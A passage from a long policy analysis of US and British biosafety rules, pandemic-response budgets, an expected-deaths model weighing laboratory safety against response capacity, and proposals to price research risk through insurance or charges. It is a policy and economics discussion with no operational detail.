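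### What the restrictions have cost research

The 2014 funding pause is one example of how a narrow restriction works in practice. When the NIH lifted it in 2017, The New York Times reported that it had originally affected 21 projects, three more than Lipsitch and Inglesby had counted. The newspaper also reported that the NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on the MERS coronavirus. Scientists studying MERS had wanted an animal in which to test drugs and vaccines.

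About half of the projects therefore went ahead, which limited the loss but also suggests that the original boundary was too wide, or that officials hadn't thought enough about countermeasures when they drew it. The other 11 projects waited up to three years for a permanent review process. A pause does little harm if the government quickly decides what to do next, but the decisions after the 2014 and 2025 pauses took far longer than scientists had reason to expect.

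The 2025 suspensions covered more projects and seem less well aimed. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 that the NIH had suspended by July. Most of the tuberculosis awards funded searches for the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some funded attempts to weaken it. Officials had flagged 12 of the awards because the work might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. Huxiu reported that other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

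Accounts of how this happened differ. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that the NIH's Matthew Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. In a statement OncoDaily republished as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH replied that its staff had been asked only to list projects that might qualify, and had "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding which ones did.

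Both accounts can be true. A broad first list is reasonable if experts check it within a few weeks and release the harmless projects. These 40 projects were still on hold in late November 2026, about 16 months later, and had lost more than 50 project-years in total. Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, so the loss could have been several times larger.

Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. Suppose research will eventually produce a drug or vaccine that cuts this by a tenth, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it depends on the suspended projects. Each year of delay would then cause 1,300 expected deaths. A worker running the experiments could catch a resistant strain and infect others, but the disease spreads too slowly to cause a sudden pandemic.

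Klotz's upper estimate for one facility working on the most dangerous flu viruses was 8,700 expected deaths a year. By these rough figures, stopping one such facility would do more good than the tuberculosis suspensions do harm, but a ban that stopped only tuberculosis research would increase deaths. The policy's value therefore depends heavily on how accurately officials choose which projects to stop, and the 2025 list gives little reason to think they choose well.

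Most of the paperwork is a smaller problem. Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must declare whether the project might fall under the ban, even if it is about pond ecology. If 50,000 applicants a year each spent an extra hour on this, it would take the time of about 28 full-time staff nationwide. Institutions must also appoint a responsible official, train researchers every year and form a review committee if they propose work that might qualify. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of "substantial new burdens" under the 2024 policy, which was narrower than the new one because it applied to a fixed list of agents rather than to all agents.

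The policy may do more harm by discouraging scientists from proposing research. Gronvall thinks it is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology worries that heavy penalties and broad wording will drive scientists away from valuable work. Nobody can count the applications that scientists decide not to write, but a young researcher with a choice of subjects has a reason to avoid one that could cost a university five years of funding.

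Segal's organisation represents the scientists whom the rules would restrict, so it has an interest in looser ones. But Lipsitch, who wants tighter rules, shares the concern that vague wording will hold back low-risk research. In 2024 Lipsitch gave the earlier policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the guidance before it (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Lipsitch's main disappointment then was that the public would learn too little about risky projects. The new board's yearly reports could partly correct this.

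### Laboratories that federal grants do not reach

A university that takes federal money must report any privately funded gain-of-function research to its main federal funder once a year. The policy encourages the university to prevent such work but does not ban the work. A company without federal funding does not even have to report, although failing to adopt similar safeguards could hurt its chances if it later applied for a grant. The government acknowledges that only Congress can stop all such research. The new DNA rules have the same gap, because suppliers that sell only to private customers don't have to screen their orders.

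A foreign laboratory may improve its safety to keep an American grant. The United States loses this influence over laboratories in China under its complete ban on funding work in countries of concern. The ban keeps American taxpayers from funding work that causes an accident there, but it does not necessarily make an accident less likely.

Britain regulates laboratories through workplace safety law, so its rules apply whoever pays for the research. Laboratories must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, before they first work with dangerous pathogens, and they need its consent for the riskiest genetic modification work. Inspectors can demand improvements, stop work immediately or prosecute. The regulator considers each project and its precautions instead of using a list of barred outcomes like the American one.

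Britain also removed a conflict of interest. Before the 2007 leak, the agriculture ministry both inspected the foot-and-mouth site and paid for much of its research. A review by Bill Callaghan, a former head of the Health and Safety Commission, recommended a single independent regulator, and the Health and Safety Executive took over inspections of laboratories that work with animal pathogens. The British regulator has a wider role than the new American board, which will review proposals but not inspect buildings.

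Inspection has not stopped accidents. In 2014 The Guardian reported more than 100 accidents and near misses at British laboratories over about five years. In one, a government laboratory mistakenly sent live anthrax to other laboratories. Nobody can say whether Britain did better than the United States without knowing how many hours people worked and how many accidents other countries failed to record. However, Britain's system clearly has a wider reach, and it can make a laboratory safer without ending the research.

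**Legislation in Congress.** Some American experts also want an independent regulator, and Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*. Congress has considered narrower measures. A Senate bill from February 2025 would deny federal research grants to institutions that carry out certain gain-of-function research, and two bills from March 2025 would create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk work, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog.

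Moffit and Redfield support the Senate version of the board proposal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, the bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board of eight specialists appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Unlike the board in the July policy, this board could overrule a funding agency, and a later president could not abolish it by issuing a new policy. It would still have no power over research that receives no federal money.

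The U.S. *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) has been waiting for a vote in the full Senate since 17 September 2025. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and the only federal review board will be the one that the agencies were supposed to set up in October.

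## Whether the two compete for the same money

A review board of eight specialists would cost very little compared with a vaccine programme. If most laboratory safety measures are similarly cheap, a government can pay for them without giving up much of its response capacity. The minister still can't spend the same 100 million dollars on both, but the choice matters less if either priority could easily be funded from another source.

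### What the United States spends on response

The US government pays for much of its vaccine and drug development through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies take promising products through late trials. BARDA is part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), an agency of the health department. The table shows what Congress enacted for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and what the White House requested for 2027, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

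| Programme | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,050 million | $654 million |
| Project BioShield, which buys new countermeasures | $850 million | $725 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $308 million | $308 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million |
| Grants to prepare hospitals | $240 million | Nothing |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence, mainly domestic drug manufacturing | $10 million | $327 million |

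About $105 million of the cut to BARDA would simply move to a separate budget line for salaries, leaving a real cut of about $290 million, or 28 per cent. The White House would also abolish the hospital grants and add $317 million to the line that helps companies make drug ingredients, antibiotics and other supplies in the United States. These proposals trade one kind of preparedness against another and don't involve laboratory safety.

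Congress does not have to accept the request. A House committee approved its 2027 health spending bill in June on a party-line vote, so passage by the full House was uncertain, according to the Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026). The Senate committee's version followed in November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Congress had apparently not passed a final law by early December.

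The CDC received $9.2 billion for its main public health programmes in 2026, including $913 million for preparedness and response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). But the agency might not spend all the money Congress provides. By mid-May 2026 the Trump administration had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, more than five times BARDA's yearly budget.

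### What the agencies say they need

ASPR, the NIH, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration estimate that they need $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures between 2025 and 2029. That is $33.5 billion more than they would receive if funding stayed at the level the White House proposed for 2026, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The $53.5 billion figure that circulated in July, after CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, covers the last three years of the same plan and is not an additional request.

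The officials calculated the need "without regard to competing priorities", so the total is closer to a wish list than a budget. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the gap. The plan would raise spending on BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, about eight times what the White House has requested for that year. It's doubtful that any agency could spend such an increase well in one year.

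The gap is also somewhat overstated, because Congress gave the three programmes and the stockpile about $675 million more in 2026 than the White House had proposed. If Congress kept funding at those levels from 2027 to 2029, the gap would shrink by about $2 billion, but the minister's $100 million would still fill only about 0.3 per cent of the smaller gap. Taking money from laboratory safety would therefore do very little to meet the need.

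Global estimates are just as uncertain. Chawla, Schmunis and Zindel (2023), in *Strategic prioritisation*, found estimates of $15 billion to $50 billion for the new investment needed to close the world's gaps in preparedness. The WHO and the World Bank put the yearly need at $31.1 billion, of which $10.5 billion must come from international sources. According to Gavi's *Preventing the next pandemic*, the Pandemic Fund had awarded $885 million over about three years, less than 3 per cent of the international funding needed over that period.

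Clarke, Patouillard and colleagues (2022), in *The costs of improving health emergency preparedness*, reviewed ten studies and found an even wider range of cost estimates, from $1.6 billion to $43 billion a year. Some studies covered only poorer countries; others covered the whole world and included vaccine research. None gave enough detail to show exactly what the money would buy, where, and at what price.

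Competition for money is most severe in poor countries. Chawla and colleagues counted 51 low-income countries whose governments spend less than $50 per person a year on health. In these countries, new surveillance may take money from basic clinics. They propose a minimum package instead of the full plan. In Sierra Leone, the minimum package would cost about $3 million to set up and $7.3 million a year to run, compared with $47 million and $58 million for the full plan. The minister's $100 million could pay for the minimum package there for 13 years.

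### What laboratory safety costs

These budgets and studies contain no comparable total for laboratory safety. The CDC helps run the licensing programme for dangerous pathogens, but its main budget headings don't list spending on oversight, inspection or biosafety research separately. Universities usually pay their safety officers and committees out of the overheads they charge on research grants, which makes the cost even harder to separate.

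Clarke and colleagues compared the studies across 18 areas of preparedness, one of which combines biosafety and biosecurity. The closest thing to a global figure is a 2012 World Bank estimate that better disease control in 139 low- and middle-income countries would cost up to $3.4 billion a year. Clarke and colleagues attributed 12 per cent of this, or about $400 million, to biosafety and biosecurity by dividing the cost of each activity equally among all the areas it might serve. When they used their own judgement to divide the costs instead, biosafety was no longer among the three largest.

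If each of the world's roughly 530 high-containment laboratories spent $500,000 a year on safety staff, training and inspection, the total would be about $265 million, or a quarter of BARDA's budget. Maintaining a BSL-4 laboratory can alone cost far more than $500,000, but even if the average were ten times higher, the total would be less than a tenth of the $31.1 billion that the WHO and the World Bank want for preparedness. Governments could therefore improve laboratory safety a great deal with a small share of what they are being asked to spend on response.

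### Whether savings on one side reach the other

American agencies can spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. The 2026 spending law made its detailed tables of amounts for the CDC binding, whereas in earlier years such tables had usually been nonbinding instructions. If the CDC ended a surveillance project, it could not simply spend the savings on laboratory inspections.

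Congress could move money between pandemic response and laboratory safety, because the same bill funds BARDA, the NIH and the CDC. But that bill also covers schools, job training and much else, so money taken from a vaccine programme could just as easily go to schools as to laboratory safety. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding for 2027, about 200 times what BARDA received in 2026.

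In May 2025 the health department cancelled $766 million in contracts with Moderna to develop mRNA vaccines against flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, including H5N1. The government also lost its right to buy doses in advance. According to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*, department spokesman Andrew Nixon said further investment in the H5N1 vaccine was "not scientifically or ethically justifiable" and cited harmful effects of the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines.

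Nixon cited no published analysis, and the evidence that KFF Health News reviewed suggests the opposite. In a trial of more than 30,000 people, harmful effects of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine were rare and temporary. A study of 2.5 million people found about 2 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, per 100,000 people who received Pfizer's vaccine. COVID-19 causes 10 to 105 cases per 100,000. These results don't support abandoning mRNA technology, though they don't prove that a new bird flu vaccine would be safe.

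Critics mainly worried about speed. Rick Bright, a former director of BARDA, said that making a vaccine in eggs or cells can take ten months after scientists sequence a new strain. A bird flu pandemic could also kill the chickens that supply the eggs. The United States has older H5N1 vaccines, but nobody knew how well they would work against the strain in circulation. Other groups are continuing similar work, including an Argentine company testing an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, so the world lost less than the United States, where people might have to wait for doses made abroad.

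It is unclear where the Moderna money went. The administration put $500 million into vaccines made from inactivated whole viruses, a much older method. That money probably didn't come from the cancelled contracts, because the administration announced it on 1 May, about four weeks before the cancellation. In August 2025 the department began to wind down another 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the funding would shift to other vaccine platforms, which would also keep it in vaccine development rather than move it to laboratory safety.

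The government also tightened its rules on research during the same months, and by July the NIH had suspended more than 40 projects. If each project cost as much as the revived bat coronavirus grant, $576,000 a year, the suspensions would free about $23 million a year, or 2 per cent of BARDA's budget. The government didn't need the vaccine money to pay for the restrictions, and the restrictions saved far too little to replace it.

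The government could have tightened the rules and kept the contracts. Instead it reduced response capacity without noticeably increasing laboratory funding. The change of vaccine method may also have added a little laboratory risk. KFF Health News describes work with inactivated flu viruses as riskier for researchers, and manufacturers have to grow the virus before they can inactivate it.

### Why the returns quoted for "prevention" don't apply to laboratories

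Most of the very high returns that experts often quote for pandemic prevention concern spillover, so they don't support the argument for laboratory safety. In *Prevention of zoonotic spillover*, Markotter, Mettenleiter and colleagues (2023) define prevention as stopping pathogens from passing from animals to people, which excludes preventing laboratory accidents. They put the cost of prevention at $10 billion to $31 billion a year.

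The World Bank's *Putting Pandemics Behind Us* (2022) estimates that prevention would cost $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year. About $2.1 billion would go to veterinary services, $5 billion to protecting farms from disease, and $3.2 billion to $4.4 billion to slowing deforestation. The estimate includes nothing for laboratory safety. The World Bank calls any such global figure "a mere approximation", since actual costs depend on conditions in each country.

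The World Bank also quotes an annual return of up to 86 per cent, from its 2012 study of a smaller programme of disease control in poorer countries. The return would be lower if the programme prevented fewer pandemics than expected (World Bank, 2021).

Other organisations have overstated the case. The World Bank compared the cost of prevention with about $30 billion a year for preparedness. Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, describes the $30 billion as the cost of managing a pandemic and concludes that prevention returns three dollars for each dollar spent. But the comparison shows only that prevention costs about a third as much as preparedness, not how many deaths either would prevent.

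Tao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026*, quote a return of more than 1,100 per cent, on the basis that spending $3 billion a year could save $37 billion. Their review covers 312 studies, but they acknowledge that its figures for returns rest largely on a single modelling exercise by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, so the result is no more certain for being included in the review.

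Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022) make the most detailed case in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*. They propose spending about $20 billion a year on surveillance, control of the wildlife trade and forest protection. Using outbreaks since 1918, they estimate that new animal viruses cause 3.3 million expected deaths a year, and they value those lives at $350 billion to $21 trillion. The range is wide because they used much lower values for lives in poor countries.

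Bernstein and colleagues say that even a 1 per cent reduction in the risk would justify the cost. That is true at the higher values of a life, but at the lowest value a 1 per cent reduction would save lives worth only $3.5 billion, and the programme would have to cut deaths by almost 6 per cent to pay for itself. Excluding the 1918 flu lowers expected deaths to 0.4 million a year, and the programme would have to prevent half of them. Including their estimate of $212 billion a year in income lost to outbreaks would lower these thresholds to about 4 and 8 per cent.

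An earlier costing by some of the same scientists, Dobson and colleagues (2020), was more cautious. It required the chance of another pandemic to fall by about a quarter, according to *Infection threat shapes our social instincts*. More than 90 per cent of the cost was for reducing deforestation and the trade in wild meat. Bernstein and colleagues also admit that they don't know the most important number, which is how far their measures would reduce the emergence of new diseases.

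Even if these estimates were reliable, they would not help the minister judge the value of repairing a laboratory's drains or testing its workers. Protecting forests also reduces carbon emissions, and safer farms lose fewer animals, so both can be worthwhile even if they prevent no pandemics. Bernstein and colleagues also want a global programme to discover animal viruses. Esvelt and the NIH leaders consider such work dangerous, so part of this "prevention" budget would pay for research that some advocates of laboratory safety want to stop.

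The return on laboratory safety has to be estimated separately. If spending $100 million cut the worldwide risk of accidents by a tenth for one year, Gryphon's range implies that each life saved would cost between about $3,000 and $3 million. Laboratory safety would be an excellent investment at $3,000 per life, but at $3 million the minister could probably save more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

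### Laboratories, staff and political attention

Some shortages are harder to solve with money. The CDC often uses its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta to test countermeasures against viruses such as Ebola. If one of these laboratories closed for six weeks a year for safety work, it would lose about 12 per cent of its testing time. A government can build another laboratory, but that takes years and creates another place where accidents can happen.

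Skilled staff are also scarce. In two of the studies that Clarke and colleagues reviewed, personnel were the largest cost. Someone trained to work safely with dangerous viruses could supervise a laboratory's precautions or help develop a vaccine, but not both at once. If a country has too few of these people, extra money may at first only raise their salaries. Training more of them would help both priorities, and dismissing them harms both. By mid-2025 the US health department had lost about a quarter of its staff, according to KFF Health News.

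Safety rules also take up scientists' time, especially for the few who work with the pathogens most likely to require a vaccine. In an emergency, a month's wait for approval could matter more than the cost of the review.

Political attention may be the scarcest resource. Markotter and colleagues argue that politicians find it easier to fund the response to a visible crisis than to fund prevention, because nobody sees an outbreak that was prevented. Preparedness has a similar problem in the years between pandemics. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that divided responsibility among American health agencies creates competing interests and prevents clear priorities.

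Pandemic response and laboratory safety need different kinds of attention. Response capacity needs money every year, so its supporters have to win the same argument repeatedly. An independent laboratory regulator would also need a yearly budget, but the hardest step is passing the law that creates it.

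## How spending on one changes the value of the other

Money spent on vaccines changes how many lives laboratory inspections can save, and vice versa, even if Congress never moves money between the two. Policymakers can estimate this effect by combining the chance of a pandemic, its size and the success of the response.

### A model of expected deaths

Expected deaths a year = (N + L) × D × (1 − R)

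N is the yearly probability of a natural pandemic, and L is the yearly probability of one that starts in a laboratory. D is the number of people a pandemic would kill without extra response, and R is the share of those deaths that the extra response averts. Laboratory safety lowers L, and response capacity raises R.

Economists use the same distinction for losses of every kind. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separated "self-protection", which makes a loss less likely, from "self-insurance", which makes it smaller. Replacing old wiring in a house is self-protection against fire, and installing sprinklers is self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries. In these terms, laboratory safety is self-protection and pandemic response is self-insurance.

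Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a natural pandemic is 2 per cent a year, the risk of one starting in a laboratory is 0.2 per cent a year, and either would kill 20 million people. The natural figure is close to published estimates, but estimates of the laboratory risk vary enormously.

| What the government does | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 440,000 | 0 |
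| Halves the laboratory risk | 420,000 | 20,000 |
| Builds a response that averts 30% of deaths | 308,000 | 132,000 |
| Both | 294,000 | 146,000 |

The lives each measure would save on its own add up to 152,000, which is 6,000 more than the government would save by doing both. The sum counts 6,000 people twice because either measure would have saved them from dying in a laboratory pandemic.

The overlap reduces the value of laboratory safety much more than the value of response. With the response in place, halving the laboratory risk saves 14,000 lives a year instead of 20,000, a drop of 30 per cent. Making laboratories safer reduces the number of lives the response saves from 132,000 to 126,000, a drop of less than 5 per cent, because most pandemics begin outside laboratories. A minister can therefore plan the response without knowing much about future laboratory rules, but can't plan laboratory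 safety without knowing how effective the response will be. If a future response could avert 90 per cent of deaths, halving the laboratory risk would save only 2,000 lives a year.

Cost matters as much as lives saved. If both programmes cost the same, halving the laboratory risk saves more lives than a response that averts 30 per cent of deaths only if laboratories cause more than 60 per cent of the total risk. In the example they cause 9 per cent. But if the safety programme costs a tenth as much, it needs to save only a tenth as many lives to be equally good value, which it does if laboratories cause 6 per cent of the total risk.

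Suppose the response in the example would cost the minister's whole budget and the safety programme would cost a tenth of it. Spending everything on response saves 132,000 lives. Spending a tenth on laboratories and the rest on response saves 133,400, assuming a response with 10 per cent less money averts 10 per cent fewer deaths. The gain is small because the two programmes overlap. This overlap raises the break-even laboratory share from 6 to about 8 per cent. The gain would be larger if the last tenth of the response money saved fewer lives than the first, as it often does.

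In practice, 100 million dollars would achieve far less than this, and two small programmes hardly overlap, so a country's existing response capacity matters more.

The formula assumes that a response works equally well whatever the source of the pandemic. It might work better after a laboratory accident, because scientists would already have the pathogen and its genetic sequence. It might work worse if those responsible hid the accident or the pathogen resisted existing drugs. If the response averted only 10 per cent of deaths in laboratory pandemics, halving the laboratory risk would save 18,000 lives with the response in place, almost as many as without it.

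### Layered defence

Many experts recommend several layers of defence rather than a choice between the two. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, sets out the reasoning as it applies to disasters that could kill everyone, which are much rarer than the pandemics discussed so far. Its layers are prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which stops it from becoming global; and resilience, which lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

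A disaster causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is the product of three others:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. If these are 20, 10 and 1 per cent, their product p is 0.02 per cent. Halving any of the three halves p. Cutting half a percentage point from e also halves p, but cutting the same amount from c lowers p by only a fortieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes, by asking which of the three probabilities a government can halve the most times with the money it has.

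Governments usually make the cheapest improvements to a layer first. After that, the next dollar may do more good in another layer, so a large budget should be spread over all three. Large asteroids are one exception. Almost nothing can stop the damage from spreading once one has hit the Earth, so the money should go to deflecting them and securing food supplies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also say that spreading the money tends to be best only if the total is fairly large. The argument for spreading supports DCP4's advice to invest in every phase of the pandemic cycle, but a minister with 100 million dollars to add could still do best by putting it all in one place.

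For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, halving the chance of the accident is worth as much as halving the deaths that follow. But a response that halves those deaths would also halve deaths in natural pandemics. In the example above, it would save 220,000 lives a year, 11 times as many as halving the laboratory risk. Halving the laboratory risk would therefore be the better buy only if it cost less than one-eleventh as much. It may well cost that little, since repairs and staff training cost much less than vaccine factories.

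Some critics of an even spread across prevention, response and resilience think the earlier layers deserve more. Most disasters would not come close to killing everyone, and preventing one of these saves all its victims, while a shelter built to preserve a few survivors saves hardly anyone. This argument is convincing for pandemics like COVID-19, where prevention and response matter far more than resilience. It also somewhat favors prevention over response, because even a successful response can mean months of closed schools and lost work, which death counts leave out. However, it supports prevention on farms as much as in laboratories.

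Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how one layer affects another. They give the example that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. A more important interaction for the choice between response and laboratory safety is that research meant to improve the response can start an outbreak.

### When preparedness adds to laboratory risk

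In the illustrative model, raising the share of deaths averted by one percentage point saves 4,400 lives a year. About 0.022 percentage points of extra yearly pandemic risk, or one more pandemic roughly every 4,500 years, would cancel that gain. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for work on transmissible bird flu, two laboratories could add that much risk at the low end of the range, and one laboratory could add about four times as much at the high end. By Fouchier's estimate, all the laboratories in the world together would add far less than 0.022 points.

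One percentage point is also a large effect for a single line of research. If the findings help only against a virus that causes a tenth of all pandemic deaths, they must raise the share of that virus's deaths averted by ten percentage points to raise the overall share by one.

Research can justify more risk if its benefits last. Suppose a project runs for five years and the knowledge improves the response for 20. The project could then add as much as 0.088 percentage points of risk in each of its five years before the harm outweighed the benefit. But if the results also make deliberate misuse easier, that part of the risk continues after the project ends.

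This comparison is hard to make in practice, as the growth of American laboratories shows. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government expanded its research on defence against biological weapons, which soon cost about $1 billion a year. Federal agencies, states and universities built high-containment laboratories, largely to develop medical countermeasures. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), each agency judged its own needs, and nobody assessed how many laboratories the country needed. The table shows the growth among institutions registered with the CDC to hold the listed agents.

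| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions with BSL-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Their BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved to have access to listed agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| CDC inspectors, including contractors | 25 | 28 |

These totals can't be compared with the roughly 530 high-containment laboratories that Williams and colleagues counted worldwide, because an American institution could register each room as a separate laboratory. The totals also leave out BSL-3 laboratories that hold no listed agents, and nobody knew how many of those there were. The number of working BSL-4 laboratories rose from five to seven by 2009.

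The number of registered BSL-3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 in 2004 to 49 in 2008. The programme's budget, which was 14 million dollars in 2004, fell over the same period.

Four years later the GAO and the White House science office disagreed about whether the expansion had made the country less safe. The GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that registered laboratories had reached 1,495 by 2010 and argued that more laboratories necessarily mean more risk nationwide, because each one adds some chance of an accident. The science office denied both that the number had grown and that the risk had increased.

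The GAO's evidence of growth is much better than the office's denial, although registration figures are incomplete. The GAO's argument about risk holds if the new laboratories add to the work done in the old ones, but could fail if scientists moved work out of older, less safe buildings. Using the 2004 and 2008 figures, total risk would have stayed constant only if the average risk per laboratory fell by about 70 per cent. Accidents may also depend more on the number of people handling pathogens than on the number of rooms, and the number of approved people rose by only 24 per cent. Total risk therefore probably rose, but by much less than the threefold growth in laboratories.

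Most of that added risk may have fallen on the workers. The GAO lists anthrax, tularaemia, Q fever, West Nile virus and bird flu as typical subjects of BSL-3 work, and only bird flu is an obvious pandemic threat. If the expansion had nevertheless raised the chance of a laboratory pandemic from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, the countermeasures it produced would have needed to prevent about 4.5 per cent of all pandemic deaths to offset the increase.

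The expansion also gave more people access to pathogens they could steal. If a biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters, as the FBI alleged in 2008, the government responded to an insider's attack by giving thousands more people similar access. Better vetting may have offset some of this danger, but in 2009 the GAO found that nobody had evaluated how well the new vetting programmes worked. In 2014 the GAO still could not find a government-wide projection of how many laboratories the country needed.

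Preparedness can also make laboratories safer, because vaccines protect the people who work in them. *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents* reviews records from the American biological weapons programme between 1943 and 1969. Protective equipment and training prevented most infections with anthrax and plague, which usually require a relatively large dose. They were not enough against pathogens that infect people at low doses. Before vaccines were available, there were about 15 tularaemia infections a year among workers.

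The US Army runs a vaccination programme for people who work with dangerous pathogens. It opened the programme to civilian workers in 2004 as biodefence research grew, according to the National Academies' *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research*. A new vaccine can therefore lower both L and D × (1 − R) in the formula. This benefit is most likely for pathogens that laboratories already handle in large amounts, and it doesn't require creating a more dangerous one.

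### Putting a price on research risk

Laboratories rarely pay for the danger they create for others. After the British foot-and-mouth leak of 2007, nobody could recover damages because prosecutors could not show that a specific party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

A government can control pandemic risk by regulating each activity that adds to it, capping the total or charging for it. In *Ethical Issues in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, a DCP4 chapter, Persad lists all three among the options for pandemic policy and describes a "pandemic risk budget", in which each activity uses up part of an allowed total and the most valuable activities come first. A cap on laboratory risk would make scientists compete for a limited amount of risk as they now compete for money.

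Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose that funders convert an experiment's risk into money and add it to the cost of the grant. They accept that nobody can reliably quantify an experiment's benefits, but think experts can roughly estimate its risk. Scientists would still judge whether the research was worth the total cost.

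Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 20 million people, or two expected deaths a year. If the government charged 1 million dollars for each expected death, a grant of 500,000 dollars a year would carry a risk charge of 2 million, for a full cost of 2.5 million. Reviewers would fund it only if they preferred it to 2.5 million dollars' worth of safer research. If better vaccines cut the deaths by 30 per cent, the risk charge would fall to 1.4 million dollars.

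One way to price the risk of a laboratory accident is to make laboratories liable even without negligence and require them to insure against it. Universities often cover their own losses, but none has enough money to compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make them more careful. An insurer could pay more and would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. If it charged lower premiums to laboratories with safer equipment, they would save money by installing it.

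Insurance can make people more careful if the premium depends on their precautions. Ehrlich and Becker showed that market insurance and self-protection can be complements, meaning that people buy more of both (recounted in Courbage 2001, *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*). But insurance may make a laboratory less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore require the laboratory to pay a substantial deductible on any loss.

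The main difficulty is that even the largest insurers could not pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, so the law would have to cap their liability. The United States did something similar for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Under a later version, the companies must jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond their individual insurance, but they do not have to set this money aside in advance.

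A cap on insurance payouts greatly weakens the incentive to reduce pandemic risks. If the cap were $10 billion and a pandemic cost $10 trillion, the premium would reflect only a thousandth of the expected harm. Insurance is better suited to accidents such as the foot-and-mouth leak, where an insurer could pay the whole bill.

The market would also be small, and assessing the risk might cost an insurer more than it could earn. In 2017 Farquhar and colleagues found some interest among insurers but no working market. NTI, which helped produce the Global Health Security Index, has since planned to bring researchers and insurers together to look for common safety standards.

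A public body could instead commission the risk assessment and charge laboratories directly. This needs neither private insurers nor a cap. It can also cover deliberate misuse, where a court would struggle to link an attack to the paper that helped the attacker. But the officials who set the charge would have no profit at stake, and scientists or politicians could press them to change it.

Either method needs an estimate of the accident rate that people accept. If the government values a death at 1 million dollars and assumes 20 million deaths, Fouchier's estimate implies a charge of about 600 dollars a year for the Rotterdam laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's implies at least 2 billion dollars a year for a laboratory doing such work. The smaller charge would change nothing and the larger one would end the research, so people would argue about the charge instead of the accident rate.

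A charge would still be useful where estimates are closer together, or for comparing two ways of doing the same experiment. If one method is ten times safer, its risk charge should be a tenth as large, even if nobody agrees on the exact amount.

Pricing could also lead laboratories to hide accidents if they expect a higher premium after one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding such increases or ignoring recent accidents when setting a charge. This protects reporting but discards some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. Research might also move to countries without a charge. Farquhar and colleagues think many scientists would rather stay at leading laboratories, and suggest that journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain work.

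Universities would need larger grants to pay the new costs. Much of this would not be new spending for the government as a whole, because it already pays for accidents when they happen. Under a charge, it would instead pay a predictable amount beforehand, through the agencies that decide which research to fund.

### Whether a better response encourages riskier research

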